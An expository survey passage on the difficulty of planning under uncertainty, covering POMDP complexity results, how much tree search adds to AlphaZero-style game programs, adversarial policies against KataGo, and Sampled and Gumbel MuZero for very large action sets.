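With $A$ actions, $O$ observations and a horizon of $H$ steps, there are $(AO)^H$ possible histories. For 4 actions, 4 observations and 20 steps, that is about $10^{24}$. Researchers call this exponential growth with the horizon the curse of history.

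Alternatively, the planner can compute a value for every belief, regardless of how the belief came about. There are infinitely many beliefs, so the planner has to round them to points on a grid, with one coordinate for each state. The number of grid points grows rapidly with the number of states, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. If rounding may change the probabilities by at most 0.1 in total, a standard grid has 41 points for two states, about $2 \times 10^{15}$ for ten and about $4 \times 10^{32}$ for twenty.

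A planner can work with beliefs if there are few states and with histories if the horizon is short, but planning becomes difficult when there are many states and the horizon is long. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, divide earlier approaches to this problem into those that assume the beliefs an agent can reach are few or simple and those that assume the distant past stops mattering.

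### Observable problems

In the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's hardness proofs, the agent receives no information about the state at all. Golowich and colleagues therefore asked whether planning becomes easier if every observation is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP observable if there is a number $\kappa > 0$ such that, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\sum_o \big|\Pr(o \mid b) - \Pr(o \mid b')\big| \;\ge\; \kappa \sum_s \big|b(s) - b'(s)\big|.$$

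In words, if two agents hold different beliefs, the observations they expect must differ by at least $\kappa$ times as much as their beliefs do. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a $\kappa$ of 1/2. In the tiger problem, listening has a $\kappa$ of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, but opening a door has a $\kappa$ of 0 because the growl the agent hears afterward is random.

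This condition is stronger than being able to tell any two states apart. For example, a state might consist of two bits, with a sensor that reports the position and value of one bit, picked at random each time. Any two states differ in at least one bit, so the sensor can distinguish them. But a belief split evenly between 00 and 11 predicts the same reports as one split evenly between 01 and 10. Golowich and colleagues proved that being able to tell individual states apart is not enough to make planning easy.

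Their algorithm relies on forgetting. Suppose the tiger is on the left and two agents each hear three growls from that side. One starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is there and ends at 0.995. The other starts at 0.15 and ends at 0.97, so a gap of 0.35 has shrunk to about 0.025. An unlucky observation can also push two beliefs apart, but on average they converge. If one agent starts with the correct belief and the other treats all states as equally likely, the expected distance between their beliefs after $t$ steps is at most

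$$S\,(1 - \kappa^4)^t.$$

Earlier work had proved only a much slower convergence, which would have required a memory longer than the horizon itself.

A planner can therefore pretend that it knew nothing $t$ steps ago and base each decision on the last $t$ actions and observations. It lists every possible sequence of that length and works out their values backwards from the end. Because the error shrinks exponentially with $t$, the sequences only need to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward, with at most 1 point per step, the planner needs time of at most

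$$H\,(OA)^{C \log(SH/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Growth of this kind is called quasipolynomial and lies between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, $n^3$ is a billion, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

Golowich and colleagues also showed that nobody is likely to do much better. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which a standard problem in logic, satisfiability, takes exponential time. It then follows that no algorithm can solve every observable problem in time

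$$(SAHO)^{o(\log(SAHO/\varepsilon)/\kappa)},$$

where the $o$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. This rules out a polynomial algorithm even when $\kappa$ is fixed. The two bounds still leave room for improvement in how the exponent depends on $\kappa$.

The algorithm is far from practical. With a $\kappa$ of 1/2, 100 states, 100 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 184 even if $C$ is only 1. The planner would need to remember 184 steps of a problem that lasts 100, so limiting its memory would save nothing. Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as states, which is a demanding condition for a sensor. Kaelbling and her co-authors worked on a robot navigation problem with 89 states and 16 observations, which cannot meet it.

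### Decodable problems

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if there is a rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone that is right with a probability of at least $\rho$, whichever state is the true one. If $D(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the rule guesses $s$ after observation $o$, then for every state $s$

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid s)\, D(s \mid o) \;\ge\; \rho.$$

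In the tiger problem, an agent that is listening can trust the growl, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.85. The growl that follows opening a door carries no information, but a random guess is still right half the time, so $\rho$ is 0.5 even though $\kappa$ is 0. A random guess among $S$ states is right with probability $1/S$, so the condition is useful only if $\rho$ stays well above $1/S$ as $S$ grows.

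Decodability allows fewer observations than states, but this limits $\rho$. With $S$ states and $O$ observations, the success probabilities for all the states add up to at most $O$, so $\rho$ cannot exceed $O/S$. For the robot with 89 states and 16 observations, the limit is 0.18. Every observable problem is also decodable, with a $\rho$ of at least $\kappa^2/9$. Decodability is easier to check than observability, because a linear program finds the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best $\kappa$ is NP-hard.

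The main theorem gives an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward in time

$$\text{poly}(\text{input size}) \times \left(\frac{C_1\, AOSH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2 \log(C_3 H/\varepsilon)/\rho},$$

with constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. For any fixed $\rho$ this is quasipolynomial. The idea is to treat some of the correct guesses as moments when the state is revealed:

1. Attach a guess to every observation. This doesn't change what the agent can achieve, because the guess contains no new information.
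2. Describe the process as if, at each step, a hidden coin decided with probability $\rho/2$ whether the guess must be correct. The chance of $L$ steps without such a reveal is $(1 - \rho/2)^L$. With $L = (2/\rho)\ln(4H^2/\varepsilon)$, longer gaps are so rare that the planner can ignore them.
3. If the agent knew when the last reveal happened, it could start from the revealed state and work out its present belief from the few actions and observations since.
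4. It doesn't know, because a forced correct guess looks like any other guess. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible time since the last reveal, at most $L$ numbers in all.
5. The planner rounds these numbers to a grid and computes values for every combination of grid point and recent history, working backwards from the end.

The grid here has only $L$ dimensions, and $L$ grows with the logarithm of the horizon. Rounding a belief directly would require a grid with one dimension for each state.

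This method works even when the agent doesn't quickly forget its initial belief. Dobson and colleagues give an example in which the states form two equally large groups. At every step, the state moves to a random place within its group and never leaves it. Half the time, the observation narrows the state down to two candidates, one from each group, so a guess is right at least a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the observation gives only a faint hint about the group, and the hint gets fainter as the groups grow. A wrong initial belief about the group therefore takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states to wear off, which is too long for a planner that remembers only recent events. The new method preserves what the agent learned earlier in the probabilities for the reveal times.

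The hardness result for observable problems also applies to decodable ones, since every observable problem is decodable, so a polynomial algorithm is unlikely here too. The numbers are again far from practical. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, 100 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, $L$ is 52. Even with only 3 actions, 2 observations and 2 states, the bound on the number of recent histories is $12^{52}$, or about $10^{56}$. Both papers change what theorists know about the growth of the problem, but neither offers a program that anyone would run. (ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a special case of the 2026 theorem, which the three researchers then generalised and simplified.)

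### Small belief covers

Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, started from a practical puzzle about a test problem called Tag, in which a robot hunts a moving target on a map with 29 cells. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when they are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states and was among the largest POMDPs anyone had tried to solve when it first appeared. Two years later, a new program found a good approximate solution in less than a minute.

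Their explanation is that the beliefs an agent can actually reach may be close to a small number of representative ones. The covering number $N(\delta)$ is the smallest number of points such that every reachable belief lies within a distance $\delta$ of one of them. For fixed numbers of states, actions and observations, Hsu and colleagues prove that a planner can estimate the value of the current belief to within $\varepsilon$ in time of order

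$$N(\delta)^2 \, \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}{2R_{\max}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2 \varepsilon}{4\gamma R_{\max}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward.

The algorithm plans directly by searching the tree of beliefs to a fixed depth and storing the value of each belief it has finished evaluating. When it reaches a belief close enough to a stored one at the same depth, it reuses the stored value instead of searching further. The agent can run this search at every decision.

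Hsu and colleagues' program solved Tag in under five seconds, even though the reachable beliefs spread over at least 860 dimensions. The robot always knows its own position, so its uncertainty at any moment concerns only the 29 cells where the target might be. The beliefs therefore behave like a collection of 29-dimensional spaces.

Precise observations reduce the covering number because they leave few possible states. Very vague beliefs can also reduce it if they are smooth enough to describe with a few numbers. In *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning*, Zhang, Littman and Chen found that the covering number was a far better measure of difficulty than the number of states on several small benchmark problems.

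The theorem requires a small cover for every belief the agent could reach, even those it would reach only by acting badly. A more useful theorem would require a cover only for the beliefs that arise under an optimal policy, but Hsu and colleagues proved that planning under this weaker condition is again NP-hard. If a suitable cover of those beliefs is supplied, however, the planner can find a good approximation in polynomial time. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in identifying those beliefs. A learned policy could help because following it leads to roughly the beliefs that good play would reach, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy.

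### Hard classes and easy instances

Complexity classes are a poor guide to where planning works. Chess generalized to boards of any size provably takes more than polynomial time to solve, while nobody has proved this for POMDPs whose states are listed explicitly. Yet direct planning works very well in chess. A complexity class describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with problem size, whereas real chess has a board of one fixed size. A chess program can also win without solving the game, by choosing better moves than its opponent.

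The positive theorems have a similar limitation, since they give conditions under which planning is easier but don't show that it is hard when those conditions fail. The robot problem with 89 states is not observable, and its $\rho$ is at most 0.18, but Kaelbling and her co-authors reported a very good approximate solution in the 1990s. To predict how a planner will do in a particular domain, one would have to know how informative the observations are and how many substantially different beliefs come up in practice, neither of which follows from the complexity class.

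The theorems on observability, decodability and belief covers also assume a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilities. A planner facing an opponent like player 1 in the coin game cannot compute $\kappa$ or $\rho$ from the rules alone.

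## Board-game experiments with search switched on and off

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero combine a tree search with a neural network that proposes moves and evaluates positions. The network can also play alone by choosing the move it rates highest. Matches between the network alone and the network with search are the most direct way to measure how much the search improves play.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

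For any position $s$ the network returns a pair $(\mathbf{p}, v)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every legal move, and $v$, a number between −1 and 1, predicts the result for the player to move. The search is a form of MCTS in which $v$ replaces the rollouts and $\mathbf{p}$ steers the selection step. At each position in the tree, it follows the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

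Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average of all evaluations so far below the move, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigns to it, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has followed it. The sum runs over all moves $b$ from the same position, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how widely the program explores. The rule is a variant of an older algorithm called PUCT. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, uses it almost unchanged from the original AlphaGo.

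When the path reaches an unexpanded position, the program runs the network on it once and stores the move probabilities as the $P$ values of the new moves. It then carries $v$ back up the path, changing its sign at every ply because a good position for one player is bad for the other. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Suppose a search has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 2.

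| Move | Network's probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The bonus for B is 2 × 0.35 × 10 / 20 = 0.35, which gives B the highest total, so the next simulation tries B. If the program evaluates the new position at 0.50, B's average rises from 0.10 to (19 × 0.10 + 0.50) / 20 = 0.12. UCT's rule, which has no $P$, would have picked C because the search has tried it only twice.

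In a match the program plays the move with the most visits, which at this point is A. The visits also serve as training data. The network gave the three moves 60, 35 and 5 percent, while the search divided its visits 79, 19 and 2, so training shifts the network's probabilities towards the second set of numbers. It also shifts $v$ towards the final result of the game, $z$. The quantity that training minimises is

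$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of visits that move $a$ received, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the last term, with its small constant $c$, keeps the weights from growing too large. The better network then guides a better search, which supplies better training data. In Millidge's terms, the network amortises the search.

AlphaZero applies nearly the same method to chess and shogi. It uses the rules of the game as its simulator, whereas a later program, MuZero, has to learn them.

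### What search adds to a trained network

After 40 days of training, two versions of AlphaGo Zero played in a tournament. One searched for five seconds per move and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The other played its network's most probable move without searching and reached 3,055.

Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. That figure depends on a chain of programs with ratings in between. Silver and colleagues note that games among versions of AlphaGo alone produce unrealistically high ratings, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. But the version that beat Lee is rated 3,739, and no human games anchor the scale above that. So the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though it is clearly very large.

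Researchers have made the same comparison for several chess programs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program trained with limited computing power, and *CHSM8* (2026) includes results for Labonne's 2026 model ChessLFM.

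| Program | Game | Elo without search | Elo with search | Gain | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations |
| Limited-compute program | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 simulations |
| ChessLFM | Chess | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 | 0.76 seconds |

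Only the AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero ratings come from the same tournament, so in the other rows only the gain within each row means much. Gains are also hard to compare between games, because strong chess players often draw and draws compress the Elo scale.

Even a small amount of search improves play substantially. Ruoss and his co-authors also tested a version of each program that evaluates the position after every legal move without searching further. This one-move search accounts for 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566. Additional search eventually helps less: the limited-compute program gained only 137 points from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, compared with an average of about 320 for each earlier tenfold increase.

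In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) rated AlphaZero against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, at a range of thinking times. AlphaZero's strength rose faster than Stockfish's as thinking time increased. With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

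### Exchanging search for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much more training a network would need to make up for the lack of search. The experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a rhombic board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Over most of the range between random and perfect play, ten times more training computation added about 500 Elo.

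Jones then varied the size of the search tree used during play from 1 node to 512. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation made up for a roughly fifteenfold cut in search, until the search was down to a single node. At that rate, a network would need about 200 times as much training to play as well with one node as it does with 512, since $15^{2.3}$ is about 512 and $10^{2.3}$ is about 200.

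The value of this trade-off depends on how many moves the program will play, because training uses compute once while search uses it at every move. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, since search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's choices across all of them.

The rate at which training can be traded for search may not carry over to larger games. A 9×9 Hex program can learn perfect play in under three hours on a single graphics card, after which search cannot improve its play, whereas no program is known to play Go or chess perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, two other small games, but cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

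### Chess without search

Ruoss and his colleagues went further and trained a network to imitate a planner. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine almost 9,000 days. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without considering the moves that could follow.

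Memorisation cannot explain the result, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

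The network was also much weaker than Stockfish, which it was trained to imitate. In the tournament, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move rated 2711, 412 points above the network, which gives the network an expected score of about 9 percent. In easily won positions, the network rated many moves equally highly and sometimes switched from one winning plan to another, so the program consulted Stockfish when the network's top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

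Newer networks are stronger and need much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 on the same scale for a network that uses one pass per move and less than a fiftieth of the computation. When the network evaluates every legal move, it reaches 2466. An earlier paper on the design, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), describes this evaluation of every legal move as emulating "a search of depth 1". By that standard, Ruoss and colleagues' network also looks one ply ahead, although it rates each move directly instead of simulating it.

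The label "grandmaster" is also doubtful. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that it rests on fast online games and matches between programs. The only other record they found was a five-game exhibition against a human rated about 2100, which Leela's network won 5–0 according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Nobody has tested such a network at the slow time controls of classical tournaments.

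These networks are weak where one would expect. Miłosz and his co-authors tested Leela's network on positions with a forced checkmate and counted a success only if every move it chose kept the checkmate forced.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A mate in five is nine plies deep, and one wrong move can spoil it. Unfamiliar positions are another problem. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces before the game, the network of Ruoss et al. falls close to amateur level, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025).

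Sometimes, though, a network without search correctly evaluates a position that a very large search misjudges. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela escaped from a lost position by building a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break through. Proving that a fortress holds would require searching deeper than is practical, but its pattern is visible on the board. Their network, without search, assigned a 76 percent probability to a draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as clearly winning, and its evaluation stayed that way for more than 100 moves.

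### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that runs without a search program may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) altered the internal activations of Leela's network and observed the effect on its output. Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents future moves, and suggested that the network of Ruoss and colleagues might do the same. Such look-ahead must fit into a fixed number of layers, 15 in Leela's case, so it cannot run longer for difficult positions.

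Language models do not have that limit, because they can write more text before they answer. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways they can plan. In external planning, a separate search algorithm builds the tree and calls the model. In internal planning, the model works through possible continuations in its own text before it outputs a move. Internal planning has no separate search program to switch off, but it is still direct planning, because the model uses computation at decision time to explore possible futures.

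These models have improved quickly. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. By October, *CHSM8* listed one, QUEEN, with a rating of 2354 over 200 games. QUEEN reasons before each move, so its strength is not evidence against planning.

### How much is owed to learning

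In Go, search and learning together were far stronger than either alone. Before AlphaGo, MCTS programs had reached strong amateur level with the help of a great deal of hand-written Go knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, was rated only 89 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

The AlphaGo Zero team also kept the search and replaced AlphaGo's older network design with the new one, which raised the rating by about 1,200 points at the same five seconds per move. With a good enough network, a program needs very little search to play at a superhuman level. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 visits per move for recent versions of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. A visit is one simulation, so 64 visits are too few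 to try each of the more than 300 legal moves early in a game.

Deep Blue succeeded at chess with a hand-built evaluation formula. MCTS had played chess weakly with a conventional formula, but learning made it much stronger. AlphaZero's search, guided by a neural network, beat Stockfish, which now also evaluates positions with a small neural network. The best board-game programs therefore contain learned parts, as Millidge says successful planners in harder domains almost always do.

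### Attacks on KataGo

Elo ratings measure how well a program does against ordinary opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for a worst-case opponent instead. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using the program's own network to predict KataGo's replies. With less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacker learned to lure it into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

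More search helped KataGo against attacks, but not enough to stop them. The table also includes versions that Tseng and his co-authors attacked later. The attackers differ from version to version.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | No search | 100% |
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2024 network, trained on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
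| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Ten million visits is more than 150,000 times the threshold for superhuman play. KataGo can still lose with that many, probably because its search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring of stones as safe in all of them, averaging more evaluations repeats the error. Only lines that run as far as the capture can correct it, and the search may find them too late to save the stones.

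Tseng and his co-authors tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had adopted, was to start a small fraction of training games from hand-made examples of the attack. This cut the original attacker's win rate to 0, but after further training against the new network, the attacker won 92 percent of games. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper searches.

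For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train that version, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a type designed for images, with a transformer, and cyclic attacks also beat that program. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same blind spots.

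Search does increase the computation an attack needs. Against the version with nine rounds of defence, quadrupling the visits to 1,024 slightly more than quadrupled that computation. Even so, an exact simulator, a fully visible board and a very large search do not guarantee sound play if the value estimates are wrong in the same way throughout the tree.

### Limits of switching search off

Even when these networks play without search, they have been trained using it. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches, the newer Leela networks from games with 600 nodes of search per move, and Ruoss et al.'s network from Stockfish's searches. Their strength without search therefore comes from amortised planning. Measuring what learning achieves without any planning would require training a comparable network with no search at any stage.

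The raw network's training also explains very little of the gap of several hundred Elo points, as far as has been tested. That training prepared it to guide a search and not to play alone, which could make the comparison unfair. To test this, Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's network further in games against itself without search. Their best version gained only about 17 Elo, with a margin of error of 8, and picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates even that. A longer training run might achieve more.

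Unequal computation is a more serious problem. A search with 400 simulations runs the network about 400 times, so switching it off removes nearly all the computation as well as the planning. ChessLFM took 30 times as long per move with search as without. The three models in *CHSM8* use a single pass per move, yet one was about equal to ChessLFM with search and the other two were 50 to 70 Elo stronger. Better training may therefore make search unnecessary, at least at this level of play. At the highest level, however, nobody has found a substitute for search. With search switched on, the full Leela program gained over 100 Elo from the improved network that Monroe and his co-authors developed, and it went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

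All these games have exact rules, no chance events and no hidden information. The experiments measure how much search helps under those conditions, but they cannot show which conditions the benefit depends on. Finding that out requires experiments that change the game and keep the planner the same.

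## Experiments with very large action sets

UCT, the standard form of MCTS, tries every move from a position once before repeating any. With 50 simulations on a full-size Go board, it would therefore try 50 of the 362 possible moves and explore none of the opponent's replies. Whenever there are more actions than simulations, UCT uses every simulation to try a different first move.

AlphaZero's search avoids this by using its policy network to ignore most moves. But it still has to list every action with its probability, which is impossible if an action is a setting for every joint of a robot or a set of orders for an army. With very few simulations, the search can also pick a worse move than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind researchers have published a remedy for each problem, both based on AlphaZero's successor, MuZero.

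### Sampled MuZero

Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, dealt with the missing list. At every position in the tree, their program Sampled MuZero draws $K$ actions at random, normally from its policy network, and searches only among those. The selection rule stays the same, except that the network's probability $\pi(s,a)$ gives way to a weight proportional to

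$$\frac{\hat\beta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\,\pi(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ is the distribution the program draws from and $\hat\beta$ is the action's share of the $K$ draws.

Without this correction, the network's probabilities would count twice. Suppose the network gives action A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2 and twenty other actions 0.01 each, and that four draws produce A, A, B and one of the twenty, C. If the draws come straight from the network, $\pi$ and $\beta$ cancel, and each action's weight is its share of the draws, which is 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for C. The network's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, would give C a weight of only 0.012. This would count C's low probability a second time, because it already keeps C out of most samples of four. As $K$ grows, the visits approach those of a search over every action, with a random error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$.

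Hubert and his co-authors varied the sample size in three tasks. The humanoid is a simulated body with 21 control signals. The policy network divides each into seven settings, which makes $7^{21}$ combinations.

| Task | Possible actions | Actions sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 362 | 15 to 100 | 50 come close to searching all moves |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 18 | 2 or more | 2 are too few, 3 come close to searching all actions |
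| Humanoid running | about $6 \times 10^{17}$ | 3 to 40 | 3 are enough to learn a good policy, and more than 10 bring no gain |

The humanoid task had by far the most actions but needed one of the smallest samples. This is probably because small changes to a joint's setting have similar effects, so a sampled action only has to be close to a good one, whereas in Go the point next to the best move may be useless. The Go and Ms. Pac-Man results come from one training run per sample size, while the humanoid results come from six.

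On a humanoid with 56 control signals, Sampled MuZero beat all previously published results with less than a tenth as much practice. But these comparisons are with other complete programs, not with the same program with its search switched off, so they don't show how much of the success came from planning.

Another test is more informative about what makes planning hard. Its benchmark adds delays, randomness and partial observability to the control of simulated bodies, at three levels of severity. Each cell of the table gives Sampled MuZero's score out of 1,000, then the best score among three learned policies that don't search.

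| Body | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 861 / 734 | 517 / 399 | 245 / 138 |
| Walker | 960 / 512 | 449 / 94 | 71 / 63 |
| Quadruped | 987 / 866 | 946 / 466 | 348 / 352 |
| Humanoid | 289 / 103 | 109 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.4 |

Each body has the same controls at every difficulty level, so the number of actions can't explain the sharp drop in performance. At the hard level, Sampled MuZero keeps a clear lead only on the cart, the simplest body. The benchmark applies its complications together, so we can't tell from the results which ones caused the drop, and performance also fell for the policies without search.

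### Gumbel MuZero

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) addresses the shortage of simulations. It gives an example in which search does worse than sampling from the policy network. Three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from these probabilities yields 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable actions misses the third and gets 0.

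Their program, Gumbel MuZero, chooses its candidates at random, but in a way that keeps track of the network's probabilities:

1. For every action $a$, draw a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution. This is the distribution of $-\ln(-\ln u)$ when $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the $n$ actions with the highest $g(a) + \ln \pi(a)$ and evaluate each of them with a simulation, which gives a value $q(a)$.
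3. Play the candidate with the highest $g(a) + \ln \pi(a) + \sigma(q(a))$, where $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

The top-ranked action in step 2 is exactly a random sample from the network's policy. The top $n$ are $n$ samples without replacement, so no simulation goes to a duplicate. Searching also can't do worse on average than the network alone. Without the last term, step 3 would pick the top action from step 2, which on average earns what the network earns. Adding $\sigma(q(a))$ can change the choice only to an action with a higher value. This holds for every set of random numbers, so it also holds on average.

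In the example, the good action is among the two candidates 49 percent of the time, so the average reward lies between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how heavily $\sigma$ weights the value.

If one simulation isn't enough to judge an action, the program uses sequential halving, which splits the simulation budget evenly over several rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) used this method to design chemical plants, with 16 candidates and 200 simulations. Each candidate got 3 simulations in the first round, then the best 8 got 6 more each, the best 4 got another 12 each, and the last two got another 28 each.

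Danihelka and his co-authors trained programs for Go on a 9×9 board with between 2 and 200 simulations per move. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again managed with 2. On the full Go board with 400 simulations, which exceeds the number of possible moves, Gumbel MuZero was only as good as MuZero or slightly better, so its advantage matters mainly when simulations are scarce.

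Step 1 still requires a list of actions, but a program can draw a sample of actions, as Sampled MuZero does, and use that as the list. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) combines the two methods in this way. It also states that the guarantee requires reliable value estimates.

### StarCraft II from recorded games

That condition failed in StarCraft II, where a player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents only on recordings of about 1.4 million human games. One agent, MuZero Supervised, learned to imitate the players and predict who would win. It then searched over 20 sampled actions per position, and larger samples brought no improvement.

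| Agent | Search at play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised | Yes | 1,578 |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | No | 1,563 |
| Offline Actor-Critic | No | 1,548 |
| Fine-tuned imitation | No | 1,485 |
| MuZero Supervised | No | 1,425 |

Search added 153 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 71 percent against the same agent without search. The two actor-critic agents, which used game results to improve an imitation policy during training, came within 30 points of the agent with search and chose their actions faster, but they also had about 10 percent more training. AlphaStar, which trained by playing and used several orders of magnitude more computation, is rated 2,968 on this scale without search.

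The search also covered far fewer than the $10^{26}$ possible actions, because it improved only the type of command and the delay before the next command. The imitation policy chose the units and targets.

Using search during training, as AlphaZero does, failed completely. The policy soon collapsed to a few actions whose values the network overestimated. To find out why, Mathieu and colleagues applied the search once, trained a new policy on its choices and searched again. The new policy played worse with this second search than without it. They think this happens because the search picks actions that rarely occur in the recordings, where the value estimates are too high. A planner that picks the actions with the highest estimates will tend to pick overestimated ones, and training on those choices then builds the errors into the policy.

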